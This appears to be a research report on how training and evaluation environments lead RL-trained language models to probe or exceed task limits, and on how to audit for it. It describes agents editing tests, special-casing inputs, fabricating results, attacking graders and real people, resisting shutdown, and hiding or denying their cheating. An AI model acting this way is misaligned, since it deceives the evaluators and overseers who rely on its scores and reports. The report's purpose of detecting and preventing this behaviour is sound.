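# Environment design as a cause of boundary-testing behaviour in language models

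## What boundary-testing is and where an environment can cause it

Boundary-testing is when an AI model working on a task probes or exceeds the limits of what the task permits. Language models trained with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the scores its attempts earn, sometimes do this. They search for hidden files, try tools they weren't offered, or violate a restriction in their instructions. Correcting this behaviour requires knowing its cause, which often lies partly in the environment where the model was working.

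A case from May 2026 has most of the features of boundary-testing caused by an environment. OpenAI was training an agent, a language model that runs commands and uses tools over many steps, and gave it a spreadsheet to complete from several linked Google Drive files. The agent had no internet access, so it could not open the links, and the task was in effect impossible. This episode was a prelude to the breach of the company Hugging Face two months later, and OpenAI writes in its technical report on that breach that it had not meant to set such a task. After trying for a long time, the agent turned to one of the few things it could reach, an internal server from which agents download software packages. It tried to make that server fetch outside material on its behalf, a technique called server-side request forgery, but the attempt failed.

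### The training loop and what an environment contains

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe the loop in which such an agent learns. The developer sets a task, such as fixing a bug in a program. The model makes a rollout, which is one complete attempt, including all its reasoning and actions. A grader, which may be a set of automatic tests or a second language model with a marking scheme, scores the result, and this score is the reward. A training algorithm then changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the behaviour in high-scoring rollouts more likely. The cycle repeats over many tasks.

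Some common training algorithms compare several rollouts of the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task that every rollout passes or every rollout fails. Developers therefore look for tasks with a pass rate somewhere in between. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum of about 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, partly because a rate of zero may mean that the task is infeasible. But this filter can also admit a task that has no permitted solution. If one rollout in a hundred passes by a forbidden route, the task looks hard but feasible, and the algorithm reinforces only the rollout that broke the rules.

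The environment is everything the model acts in during training or evaluation: the instructions, tools, files, network access, other agents and grader. (Barber and Denain instead count the grader as part of the task, and they note that the field has not settled its terms.) One environment might be a code repository with a test suite, another a copy of a travel website or a spreadsheet program with a reference solution to compare against. The model's actions usually run in a sandbox, an isolated computer, which tends to contain more than its designers had in mind. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a test of whether agents exploit the machinery that scores them, gives a parser, a metadata file and a benchmark script as examples of things an agent can come across through normal exploration. The package server was part of the spreadsheet agent's environment, whatever OpenAI intended it for.

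Agents exploited their environments well before language models did. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 surprising episodes from across machine learning. In work from 2002, an evolutionary algorithm meant to produce an oscillator instead produced a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. In 2016, an agent trained on the points score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It outscored human players by 20% on average without finishing the race. Agents playing hide-and-seek in a physics simulator learned to surf on boxes and to push ramps out through the walls of the play area. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tests agents on eight safety problems in grids of at most ten by ten cells. In each grid, the agent sees a reward function R but not the performance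 function R\*, which expresses what the designers want. In one grid, the agent earns 50 points at the goal and loses one per step, and its path crosses a tile that halts it half the time. A button on a longer path disables the halting. The designers want the agent to leave the button alone, but pressing it earns the highest R. The two learning algorithms that Leike and colleagues tried learned to score well on R but did poorly on R\* where the two functions differed.

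### What counts as boundary-testing

Boundary-testing covers actions that find out or go past the limits of what the task permits, whether or not they earn reward. Trying a locked door counts. Neighbouring definitions ask for more. The UK's AI Security Institute, in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, reserves "cheating" for out-of-scope or forbidden actions that serve as a shortcut to a goal. For Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a model cheats when its solution undermines the validity of the measurement. The most exact version comes from Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, who call an operation *op* overeager if, in slightly simplified notation,

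*op* ∉ A, and either W(*op*) ≠ ∅ or S(*op*) ∩ R ≠ ∅.

Here A is the set of actions that the prompt authorises, explicitly or implicitly. W(*op*) is what the operation changes in files, processes or connections, and S(*op*) is what it reads. R (not the reward function above) is a predefined list of sensitive places, such as stored keys and command histories. A network request that a firewall stops, and that changes nothing, is still boundary-testing, although the formula does not cover it. A is the difficult term, since nobody writes it out in full, and most disagreements over whether a model crossed a line are about what A contains.

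Reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, overlaps with boundary-testing, but each can occur without the other. The CoastRunners boat hacked its reward while staying inside the game. The converse case comes from *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), an experiment with 20 programming tasks from the Linux kernel and two other large open-source projects. Gui blocked the network and removed every later version from the repositories, so the models had no way to find the finished fix. On some of the tasks, nearly every model still searched for it in the raw storage of the version-control system Git, across the rest of the disk, or on the internet. These searches could not raise the score, so boundary-testing is a safer name for them than reward hacking, the term Gui uses because the models were looking for the answer.

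Ordinary exploration is harder to distinguish from boundary-testing, because a competent engineer in an unfamiliar codebase also looks around. Gui treats listing a repository's full history on all branches as honest work, even though it can reveal changes made after the task's starting point, including the fix. By Gui's definition, a model is cheating if it searches those later changes to find the fix. The difference is the model's purpose, which an investigator can sometimes read in its reasoning and sometimes has to guess.

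An honest mistake can also look like boundary-testing. Qu and colleagues asked four coding agents to tidy a folder of five files. Two were rubbish and two belonged to the project. The fifth, named .env.old, held the only copy of the passwords for a live system, and three of the four agents deleted it. By the formula, this is overeager. But a hurried person might make the same mistake with a file called "old", and we can't tell from the deletion alone whether the agent ignored a limit or misjudged where it lay. AISI had the same difficulty when it questioned models about actions it had classed as cheating. The models often described the actions as allowed, and AISI thinks they may have genuinely misunderstood.

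Finally, some tasks instruct the model to attack. In a cybersecurity test, the model is assigned to break into a target and must leave everything else alone. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which agents were given a simulated network to break into. In 10 of 122 runs, they took action against real people and organisations. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a public open-source project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into approving it. AISI calls the actions unsanctioned, which is reasonable because permission to attack a simulation does not extend to real people on GitHub. But the agents had to infer that limit. AISI had deliberately left internet access open, and no instruction specifically ruled out deceiving people.

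### Three places where the environment can be the cause

Training can change a model by rewarding it for probing. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to make a post on a mock social media site show a particular update time, through an interface with no function for setting the time. The agent searched its surroundings, discovered that its browser ran with administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. The model received a positive reward in cases like this. OpenAI's later review found that this kind of probing became more frequent over part of a training run behind the model chiefly responsible for the breach. Experiments are needed to show whether the reward caused the increase. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which researchers planted loopholes in four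 training games. In all four, the models learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to cheat. In one game, the models edited the score field in the file they were submitting. IBM stresses that this can happen even when the reward function is correct, but that description fits some of the games better than others. One game rewarded summaries for word overlap, which is a poor measure of a summary's quality.

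An evaluation, by contrast, can elicit probing without changing the model, because the weights stay fixed. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of agents' reliability, describes how Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 attacked the machine that ran the grader by forging a cookie and sending code for that machine to execute. The paper attributes the attack to the benchmark's construction, because the task left out the submission criteria. Qu and colleagues measured a similar effect directly. They ran the coding agent Claude Code on pairs of prompts that were identical except for a passage stating what the user consented to. The agent overstepped in 0.0% of runs with the passage and 17.1% without it. The software around the model had an even larger effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs across four agent products, and rates were lowest in the product that stops to ask before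 continuing.

These figures depend on the model as well as the environment. When Qu and colleagues kept the product fixed and changed the model inside it, the rate changed by as much as 15.9 percentage points. The environment also explains only part of AISI's incident. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope, but in others the agent went out of bounds even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

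The remaining possibility is that the scoring flags a model that did nothing wrong. One of Gui's tasks was to repair a build script that failed to link a software library. Every model queried the list of installed packages, and the classification scheme put those queries in its most severe tier, although inspecting the system's build configuration is part of such a repair. Gui noticed this and reinterpreted the queries as ordinary engineering. The queries had given Claude Opus 4.8 its only flag in all 20 tasks, so the correction changes its result from occasional probing to none. Hamin and Edelman advise evaluators to put clear rules in the prompt and to standardise what agents may do on each benchmark. This advice is meant to prevent cheating, but it would also keep reviewers from judging conduct against rules that nobody had set.

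### Artefacts, dispositions and where they come from

An artefact is behaviour that depends on particular features of one environment and disappears when those features change. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way under a stated kind of condition, and it holds across environments. Stating the condition makes the claim testable. "This model probes" is too vague to check, but "this model searches outside its working folder when it cannot finish by permitted means" predicts how the model will behave in new environments.

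Research on shutdown shows that both the environment and the model can contribute to boundary-testing. Palisade Research built a setting in which models sometimes interfered with a mechanism for switching them off. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in that setting and found a misguided attempt to complete what the model took to be its main goal. When the prompt clearly stated that allowing shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting, so its resistance in that setting came from unclear priorities. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials, and also found that the strength and clarity of the instruction affected resistance. But the models differed substantially from one another, and ambiguity alone cannot explain why one model resists and another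 does not when both receive the same instruction.

A better environment will remove behaviour that is an artefact of the old one, but it won't remove a disposition that training instilled, because deleting the faulty task leaves the model's weights as they were. Working links would have prevented OpenAI's episode with the spreadsheet, but OpenAI would still not have known what the same model does at the next dead link. Gui believes that the models that searched the sealed repositories picked up the habit in training environments that leaked the answer, and kept it after the leaks were gone. That is plausible, though Gui studied finished models and could not observe their training. IBM Research has more direct evidence of persistence. The exploits its models learned carried over to new tasks, and they also raised the rate of cheating in "student" models that learned from a cheating model's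 output. Whether a tendency is stable therefore has to be tested separately from where it came from.

Researchers disagree about how far better environments could reduce boundary-testing. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which revisits the gridworlds with language models as the agents, concludes that reward hacking is a structural consequence of optimising imperfect objectives with capable models, rather than a product of particular training choices. By contrast, AISI found that every model it tested attempted to cheat some of the time, but that across developers the rate did not rise with capability. It infers that the details of training substantially affect the rate. Both conclusions could be partly right, in which case repairing environments would make boundary-testing less frequent but would not eliminate it.

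## Recording the behaviour and auditing the tasks

An investigator can begin by labelling the episodes of boundary-testing in existing logs, then inspect the tasks in which they happened. This order saves work because a large collection of tasks usually has some flaws that no model ever encountered.

The labels need care because they can determine the result. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the longest task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete reliably. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours depending on how it treated the model's cheating attempts, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR considered none of these values reliable.

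### Writing down what each task permits

Reviewers can't label a run without a list of what the task allowed, and most tasks don't come with one. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old evaluation logs for cheating and found that its own instructions had been too permissive for some tasks and too strict for others. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, which Hamin and Edelman wrote for CAISI, gives examples. In Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, the agent must find a secret string called a flag, and CAISI had never told the models not to look the flags up online. In CVE-Bench, the agent must exploit a known software vulnerability, and the instructions forbade looking up any further information about it. CAISI thought it reasonable for a model to download the program's source code, as human researchers often do, so the new rule allows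 this but forbids published analyses and exploit code. After CAISI rewrote its prompts, its system for reviewing transcripts raised fewer false alarms.

In an old log, the model was working under the instructions in force at the time. The investigator should therefore record both what each task's instructions told the model and what the designers wanted. An action that breaks a stated rule is a reason to examine the model, but if the action only goes against a wish that nobody stated, the investigator should examine the task first.

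### Labelling from logged actions

Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (May 2026) labels runs by fixed rules. The software logs every command, every file the agent reads or writes, and every change to a protected file. The rules then sort exploits into six categories:

- leakage, where the agent takes the answer from material that lies near the task but isn't part of it
- tampering with the code or settings that measure the result
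- sequence manipulation, such as forging the output of a step the agent skipped
- proxy gaming, where the output satisfies a weak format check or metric and little else
- special-casing, where the program handles only the visible test cases
- denial of evaluation, such as crashing the grader or forcing a timeout.

A run can fall into several categories. It can also be both correct and an exploit, so the benchmark reports correctness separately. Merely listing a folder doesn't normally count as an exploit. Sequence manipulation made up 31% of the exploits Thaman found, and leakage made up 24%.

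Fixed rules work less well where the meaning of an action depends on its context. In a hacking task, a command that reads the file holding the flag is cheating if the agent runs it on its own sandbox, but it is the intended solution if the agent injects it into the target machine. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) used a four-stage audit to handle this problem in about 1,500 runs on Cybench. A language model first read each transcript in full. It often missed evidence in transcripts of more than 100 messages, such as a search for flag files at step 200, so a simple program then scanned all the transcripts for suspicious patterns, erring on the side of flagging too much. The language model reconsidered each flag in context, and a person settled the remaining disagreements and spot-checked the less certain verdicts.

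CAISI's reviewers are also language models. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, they receive a marking scheme with examples of what to flag and what to leave, along with the original score and the intended solution. Several reviewers rate their confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports a detection only if the average is at least 5. Giving reviewers the intended solution helped a good deal, especially in hacking puzzles, where an odd-looking method may be the right one. CAISI also recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much, because people can discard false alarms but won't see an episode that no reviewer flagged.

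However runs are labelled, someone has to check a sample by hand, including runs that were not flagged. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, all borderline cases of listing a folder, and he found no missed exploits among the unflagged runs. That is a good result, but finding no misses in 50 runs is still consistent with a miss rate of up to about 6%. The benchmark's rules flagged only 6.5% of runs overall, so a 6% miss rate would nearly double the total.

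Investigators should count attempts as well as successes. Hamin and Edelman report that cheating produced the solution in at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs. Kouremetis and colleagues ran 22 models on the 23 medium-difficulty Cybench puzzles and found attempts in 33.0% of runs when the prompt had no rule against cheating. Some of this difference comes from counting attempts, since cheating succeeded in 78 of their 506 runs in that condition, or about 15%. They also gave every agent a web search tool and flagged searches by their wording, even if they found nothing. A count of successes would miss the guessing in CAISI's own logs, where all 14 models in the flag-guessing analysis tried to guess a flag on at least one puzzle and CAISI never saw a guess succeed. For someone studying boundary-testing, these failed guesses matter as much as successful cheating, because they also show what a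 model does when it's stuck.

### What models admit and what their reasoning shows

AISI's cheating study of July 2026 found that a model's own account is a poor substitute for the log. AISI gave five models hacking tasks, each with a hidden flag, a defined scope and a set of rules, and counted out-of-scope or forbidden shortcuts as cheating. It didn't prompt any model to cheat. A language model monitored the full reasoning and actions in each run. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much cheating the monitor missed by testing it on examples that people had identified.

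The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 runs per model:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI calls these lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases, though any remaining false alarms would inflate the figures. With 475 runs, the sampling error on GPT-5.4's rate is about three percentage points in either direction. Its lead over Mythos Preview is too large to attribute to chance, but chance could explain the differences among the three OpenAI models.

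AISI then asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. They didn't consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't reveal the cheating either. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports, from AISI's charts, that Opus 4.7 left no reasoning trace in 87% of its cheating cases. That model decides for itself how much reasoning to write before each action. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases. AISI didn't have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it left them out of this analysis. It also saw models reason about whether an action would be cheating and then take it.

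The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports a more encouraging result, that 72% of exploits by models that show their reasoning came with an explicit rationale. The model typically presented the exploit as an efficient way to do the task. Such reasoning can help explain an exploit once investigators have found it in the log. But a run without a rationale may still contain an exploit, and anyone who labelled runs from the reasoning alone would have missed the other 28%.

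### What a small sample can rule out

Suppose a model shows no boundary-testing in 40 runs. If its true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^40. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072.

A rate of about 7% is therefore still possible after 40 clean runs, which is close to Mythos Preview's rate in AISI's study. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs has only a one-in-three chance of appearing at least once in 40 runs. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 clean runs.

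The formula assumes that runs are independent, but often they aren't. Forty attempts at one task provide much more information about that task than about the model. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* used 40 task instances per model and puts an upper bound of 1.3% on the exploit rate of the two models that never exploited anything. That bound fits about 275 observations, which is the total if each instance's six steps are counted separately and 35 longer chains of steps are added. If exploits tend to cluster within an instance, the true uncertainty is larger.

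Comparisons between two settings need still more runs. Kouremetis and colleagues ran each model once per puzzle under each prompt. In cases with no cheating under either of two prompts, the outcome still switched between pass and fail 18.9% of the time. They conclude that two sets of 23 puzzles can differ by about four through chance alone, and that a difference of that size in a single model should not be attributed to the prompt.

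### Impossible tasks

Once the labels are reliable, the investigator can sort the episodes by task. If most of the episodes come from the same few tasks across several models, those are the tasks to inspect first. CAISI saw this pattern in CVE-Bench, where several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks.

An impossible task leaves the model a choice between failing and breaking a rule. AISI set one by accident when it misconfigured a hacking test. The model was so persistent that it wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert, and AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

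In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made impossible versions of programming tasks from two benchmarks. LiveCodeBench has self-contained algorithm problems, and SWE-bench has real bugs from large codebases. They used a language model to alter the tests so that they contradicted the written specification. The "one-off" alteration changes a single expected value, for example from the correct answer, 2, to 3. The "conflicting" alteration keeps the original test and adds a second one that requires a different result from the same input. In the main experiments, they instructed the agent to follow the specification and to stop if it found a flawed test. An agent could therefore pass only by violating the specification, so they used the pass rate as the cheating rate.

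GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests, although the instructions forbade this. Others wrote code that checked for the test's input, or that counted calls to a function so it could return a different result for the same input the second time. In one case, GPT-5 wrapped an error code in a new type that compared as equal to any text, so that two contradictory tests both passed.

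Zhong and colleagues also had to confirm that their altered SWE-bench tasks were impossible. They submitted the original, correct fix and an empty fix to each task, and kept the task only if both failed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. An auditor can use the same pair of submissions on ordinary tasks. If the known solution fails, something in the task or its environment is broken, and if the empty one passes, the grader is at fault. The auditor has to run the test in the agent's sandbox, with the agent's permissions and network access, because a solution that works on the designer's computer may depend on something the agent doesn't have.

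Many tasks have no known solution. A pass rate of zero doesn't show that such a task is impossible, because the models tested so far may have been too weak. "Cooling Tower", a simulated network that AISI uses for hacking tests, was unsolved until a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). By the formula above, ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%. The same caution applies to the unsolved tasks in ExploitGym, the benchmark involved in the Hugging Face breach. An auditor should label a task "unsolved" until they find an obstacle that makes it impossible, such as a contradiction between two tests or a server that the agent can't reach.

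A pass rate above zero doesn't prove that a task can be solved within the rules, since every pass may have used a forbidden route. The auditor should look for at least one pass that followed the rules.

### Missing tools and files

OpenAI's spreadsheet task was impossible because it linked to files that an offline agent couldn't open. Missing resources are common enough to deserve a separate check, and designers can introduce this flaw while trying to make an environment safer. CAISI found that agents used the internet mostly to install software packages. If designers cut the connection without supplying those packages, an honest agent has to find another source or give up. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline, but in its hacking evaluations it allows package installation and a list of approved sites.

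The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gives an example reconstructed from recurring patterns. An agent has to repair 47 failing tests, most of which fail because a database fixture (the prepared data that the tests run on) is missing. It reads the test configuration and learns that a run lasting more than 120 seconds counts as "incomplete" and is excluded from scoring. It then writes a connection routine that keeps retrying for more than 300 seconds. The missing fixture made the tests hard to repair honestly, and the scoring rule let the agent avoid being scored by stalling.

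To check for this flaw, the auditor logs in to the sandbox under the agent's account, opens every file and link that the instructions mention, and runs every tool that the task requires. The logs can narrow the search, because a "file not found" or "connection refused" message shortly before an episode suggests what the agent was trying to replace.

### Answers left within reach

A task may be feasible and still have its answer in a file the agent can read. In one task from the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the agent must extract identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes roughly eight tool calls. In one run, OpenAI's model o3 listed the task folder, found an index file that belonged to the grader, and copied the identifiers from it, finishing in two calls. CAISI made a similar setup mistake with a Cybench puzzle, leaving the flag in a configuration file that agents could open.

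The answer may also be on the internet. CAISI's logs show GPT-5 downloading a published walkthrough of a Cybench puzzle and searching it for text formatted like a flag. On SWE-bench, o3 fetched the current version of the function it was supposed to fix, which already contained the repair.

The auditor can search the sandbox for the answer or a distinctive line of the known solution. The search should cover hidden folders, version-control history and any outside site the agent can reach. Unusually short successful runs may also indicate a leaked answer. CAISI asked its reviewers to flag any success that differed from the intended solution, which also finds leaks the auditor hasn't thought of.

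### A grader the agent can read or edit

When an agent can read the grader, it can learn how little it must do to pass. Another task in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* has five steps that end with training and evaluating a small machine-learning model. The submission checker confirmed that a report contained three performance figures and that a model file existed, but it never loaded the file. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker, invented plausible figures and submitted them with an empty model file. The submission passed every visible check, and only a hidden recomputation exposed the fabrication.

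Hiding the grader doesn't help if its criterion is wrong. One CVE-Bench task asked the agent to exploit a specific vulnerability that would send a server into an endless loop, and the grader checked whether the server had stopped responding. OpenAI's GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding. Hamin and Edelman found that shortcuts of this kind produced the solution in at least 4.8% of the logs from CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench.

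From the agent's account, an auditor can try to open and change every file the grader uses, and can also submit a worthless answer in the correct format. Restoring the test files before scoring, as SWE-bench does, makes edits to them useless, but CAISI still saw several models try to edit them.

Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to near zero, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting the models read the tests but not edit them restored performance on those tasks. This restriction worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing the tests, but it couldn't stop an agent from writing code that recognises a test's input. It was less effective against OpenAI's models, which used such methods more often.

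In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman compared a baseline environment with a hardened one, in which four measures limited what the agent could read, change or forge. He modelled the baseline on common practice, with the grading scripts close to the agent's files. The exploit rates are averages over all models and tasks:

| Measure | What it does | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | | 6.5% |
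| Randomised outputs | Changes file names or embedded codes in each instance | 5.2% |
| Step verification | Requires evidence that the agent carried out each step | 4.4% |
| Reduced file access | Shows the agent only its inputs and working folders | 4.1% |
| Hardened boundaries | Runs the grader outside the sandbox with strict format checks | 3.8% |
| All four | | 0.8% |

The fall from 6.5% to 0.8% is a relative reduction of 87.7%, so most of the exploits had depended on an opportunity. Task success hardly changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%, which means the models could do the work honestly. The figures don't show that the models stopped looking for opportunities. An agent that looks for the grader's index file and finds it gone leaves only a folder listing, which the labelling rules treat as harmless.

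### Unclear permission

The baseline prompt in Kouremetis and colleagues' experiment didn't forbid searching for published solutions, and the agents had a search tool. The 33.0% rate of "cheating" in that condition therefore includes many actions that no instruction had ruled out. The rate fell to 18.6% under a standard prompt with instructions to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to search for the answer. It fell to 8.5% under a severe prompt with a list of forbidden actions, a notice that the evaluators were monitoring the run, and a threat of automatic failure. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 65.2% at baseline to 8.7% under the standard prompt and zero under the severe one.

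The models solved 26.1% of the puzzles without cheating under the baseline prompt and 34.4% under the severe one, so clear rules didn't make them less capable. The severe prompt made the rules clearer and the consequences harsher at the same time, so we can't tell which change made it work. The comparison with the standard prompt has the same problem. Separating the two causes would take prompts that vary only one at a time.

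Under the severe prompt, runs with web searches for solutions fell from 161 to 25, but runs in which the agent probed its own sandbox for the flag rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that had never probed the sandbox under the baseline prompt did so under the severe one. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that the prompt redirected some of the cheating. In seven runs under the severe prompt, the rule appeared in the model's reasoning before the model broke it, so an unstated rule can't explain those runs.

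*ImpossibleBench* suggests, more specifically, that instructions need to cover what to do when the tests contradict the specification. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. The loosest told the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests. Doing both was impossible, so an agent that favoured the tests was still obeying half of its instructions. A second prompt dropped the demand to pass the tests, yet GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time. The strictest prompt told the agent that if a test was flawed, it should stop and explain why instead of shaping its code to pass. This reduced GPT-5's rate to 1% and o3's to 33%. The wording mattered less on the SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5 cheated 66% of the time with a looser prompt and 54% with a strict one.

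Disagreement among reviewers is a useful test for whether a task's instructions make clear what is allowed. If two careful readers can't agree on whether the instructions allowed an action, the agent may not have known either. CAISI looked for transcripts on which its reviewer models disagreed and used them to find unclear rules in its marking scheme.

### No exit option

The strict prompt on the SWE-bench tasks told agents to stop if they found a flawed test, but the setup gave them no way to stop. Each failed submission returned the test results and led to another attempt. When Zhong and colleagues added an exit option, a set phrase that handed the task to a human and ended the run immediately, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Much of the cheating by the two OpenAI models seems to have depended on the run continuing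 after no honest options remained.

An exit option can also lead a model to give up on work it could have finished. Zhong and colleagues found that performance on the original tasks dropped only slightly, but an auditor shouldn't assume the same of another model. The auditor can check by offering the exit on tasks known to be solvable as well as on impossible ones, and counting how often the model takes it in each case. In a training environment, the auditor should also find out what score an honest exit receives. If it scores the same as a failure, the model loses no points by making a forbidden attempt instead, and the attempt might succeed.

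### Very large effort budgets

An agent with a large budget of time, steps or submissions can keep going after it has run out of permitted ideas. Zhong and colleagues found that allowing several submissions instead of one raised the pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on the conflicting versions from 33% to 38%, averaged over all their models. The agents also received feedback after each failure, so the increases may have come from the feedback as much as from the extra attempts.

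Kouremetis and colleagues found that in runs of up to 30 minutes or 1,000 steps, cheating could start at almost any point, not just late in the run after honest methods had failed. Under the baseline prompt, the median start was 42% of the way through. A shorter budget would have prevented some of these episodes, but many agents went looking for the answer well before they were short of time.

An auditor can plot the step at which each episode began and compare it with the number of steps that honest solutions take. If most episodes start long after honest runs have finished, an overly large step budget is a plausible cause. But cutting the budget too far can also lead to more exploitation. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* includes harder versions of its tasks with tighter limits on time and memory, and models exploited these versions more often.

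### Episodes on tasks with an honest solution

Some boundary-testing will remain after the auditor has dealt with every flaw, and the amount varies between models. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models with the same tools and instructions on tasks that all have an honest solution. In the baseline environment, the exploit rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

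A low exploit rate on easy tasks may not hold on difficult ones. The harder versions have up to ten times as much data, along with decoys, tighter limits and more hidden checks. A typical honest solution takes 23 tool calls instead of 12. None of the 13 models exploited the harder versions less often than the standard ones. R1-Zero's rate rose to 22.3%, Sonnet 4.5's to 1.8% and Opus 4.5's to 1.2%. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be convincing on their own, but the pattern across all 13 models is strong. Thaman argues that an exploit becomes attractive when it's much simpler than the honest solution. The harder versions changed several things at once, so time pressure may also have contributed.

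In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks, which is compatible with the result that agents cheat more on harder tasks when an honest solution exists. Making a solvable task harder increases the effort needed to complete it honestly. An impossible task has no honest solution, and a complicated codebase may instead hinder cheating, since the agent still has to understand the code before it can exploit the tests. Auditors should therefore compare tasks of similar difficulty and keep impossible tasks separate from hard ones.

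The most suggestive comparison in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* is between two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and the same pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, on general text. DeepSeek-V3 then learned mainly from examples of good answers, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. V3 exploited the environment 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%, and R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four families of tasks. The precision of these figures is doubtful. V3's rates by family, between 0.4% and 0.8%, are lower than a single exploit would produce in a family of ten instances with six steps each, so they can't be simple proportions of those runs. But the gap of 13 percentage points is large enough to remain even after considerable rounding.

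The comparison shows that the difference arose after pretraining, but it can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because everything else after pretraining differed too, including the training material. V3's example answers may have taught it a restraint that R1-Zero never had the chance to learn, in which case reinforcement learning would explain only part of the difference. Other developers' models show the same pattern, with OpenAI's GPT-4o at 0.9% and its reasoning model o3 at 11.8%, but those models differ in even more ways. Settling whether rewards for probing produced the difference would require matched runs, which are two training runs that are alike except for the one feature under test.

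## Finding out whether training reinforced it

An audit can show that a task would reward probing, but not that a model learned to probe from it. The model may never have found the forbidden route during training, or so many rollouts may have succeeded without probing that the probing ones scored little better than the rest. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs to know how the training algorithm turns scores into changes in the model.

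### How a broken task teaches probing

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used example of the algorithms that compare several rollouts of the same task, called a group. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, write the comparison, in slightly simplified notation, as

*a* = (*q* − *μ*) / max(*σ*, *ε*).

Here *q* is the rollout's reward, *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, and *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The result, *a*, is the rollout's advantage. A positive advantage makes the text and actions in that rollout more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely.

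Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task like OpenAI's spreadsheet with the dead links, and the grader gives 1 for a completed spreadsheet and 0 for anything else. If all eight attempts are honest and fail, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If one attempt completes the spreadsheet by getting the files through a forbidden route, the mean rises to 0.125 and the standard deviation to 0.331. That probing attempt's advantage is then (1 − 0.125)/0.331, or about +2.65, and each honest failure gets about −0.38. If the links work and four honest attempts also succeed, the mean is 0.625, the standard deviation is 0.484, and the probing attempt's advantage is only about +0.77.

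| Result of eight rollouts | Probing rollout | Each honest success | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fail honestly | | | 0 |
| One succeeds by probing | +2.65 | | −0.38 |
| One succeeds by probing, four honestly | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 |

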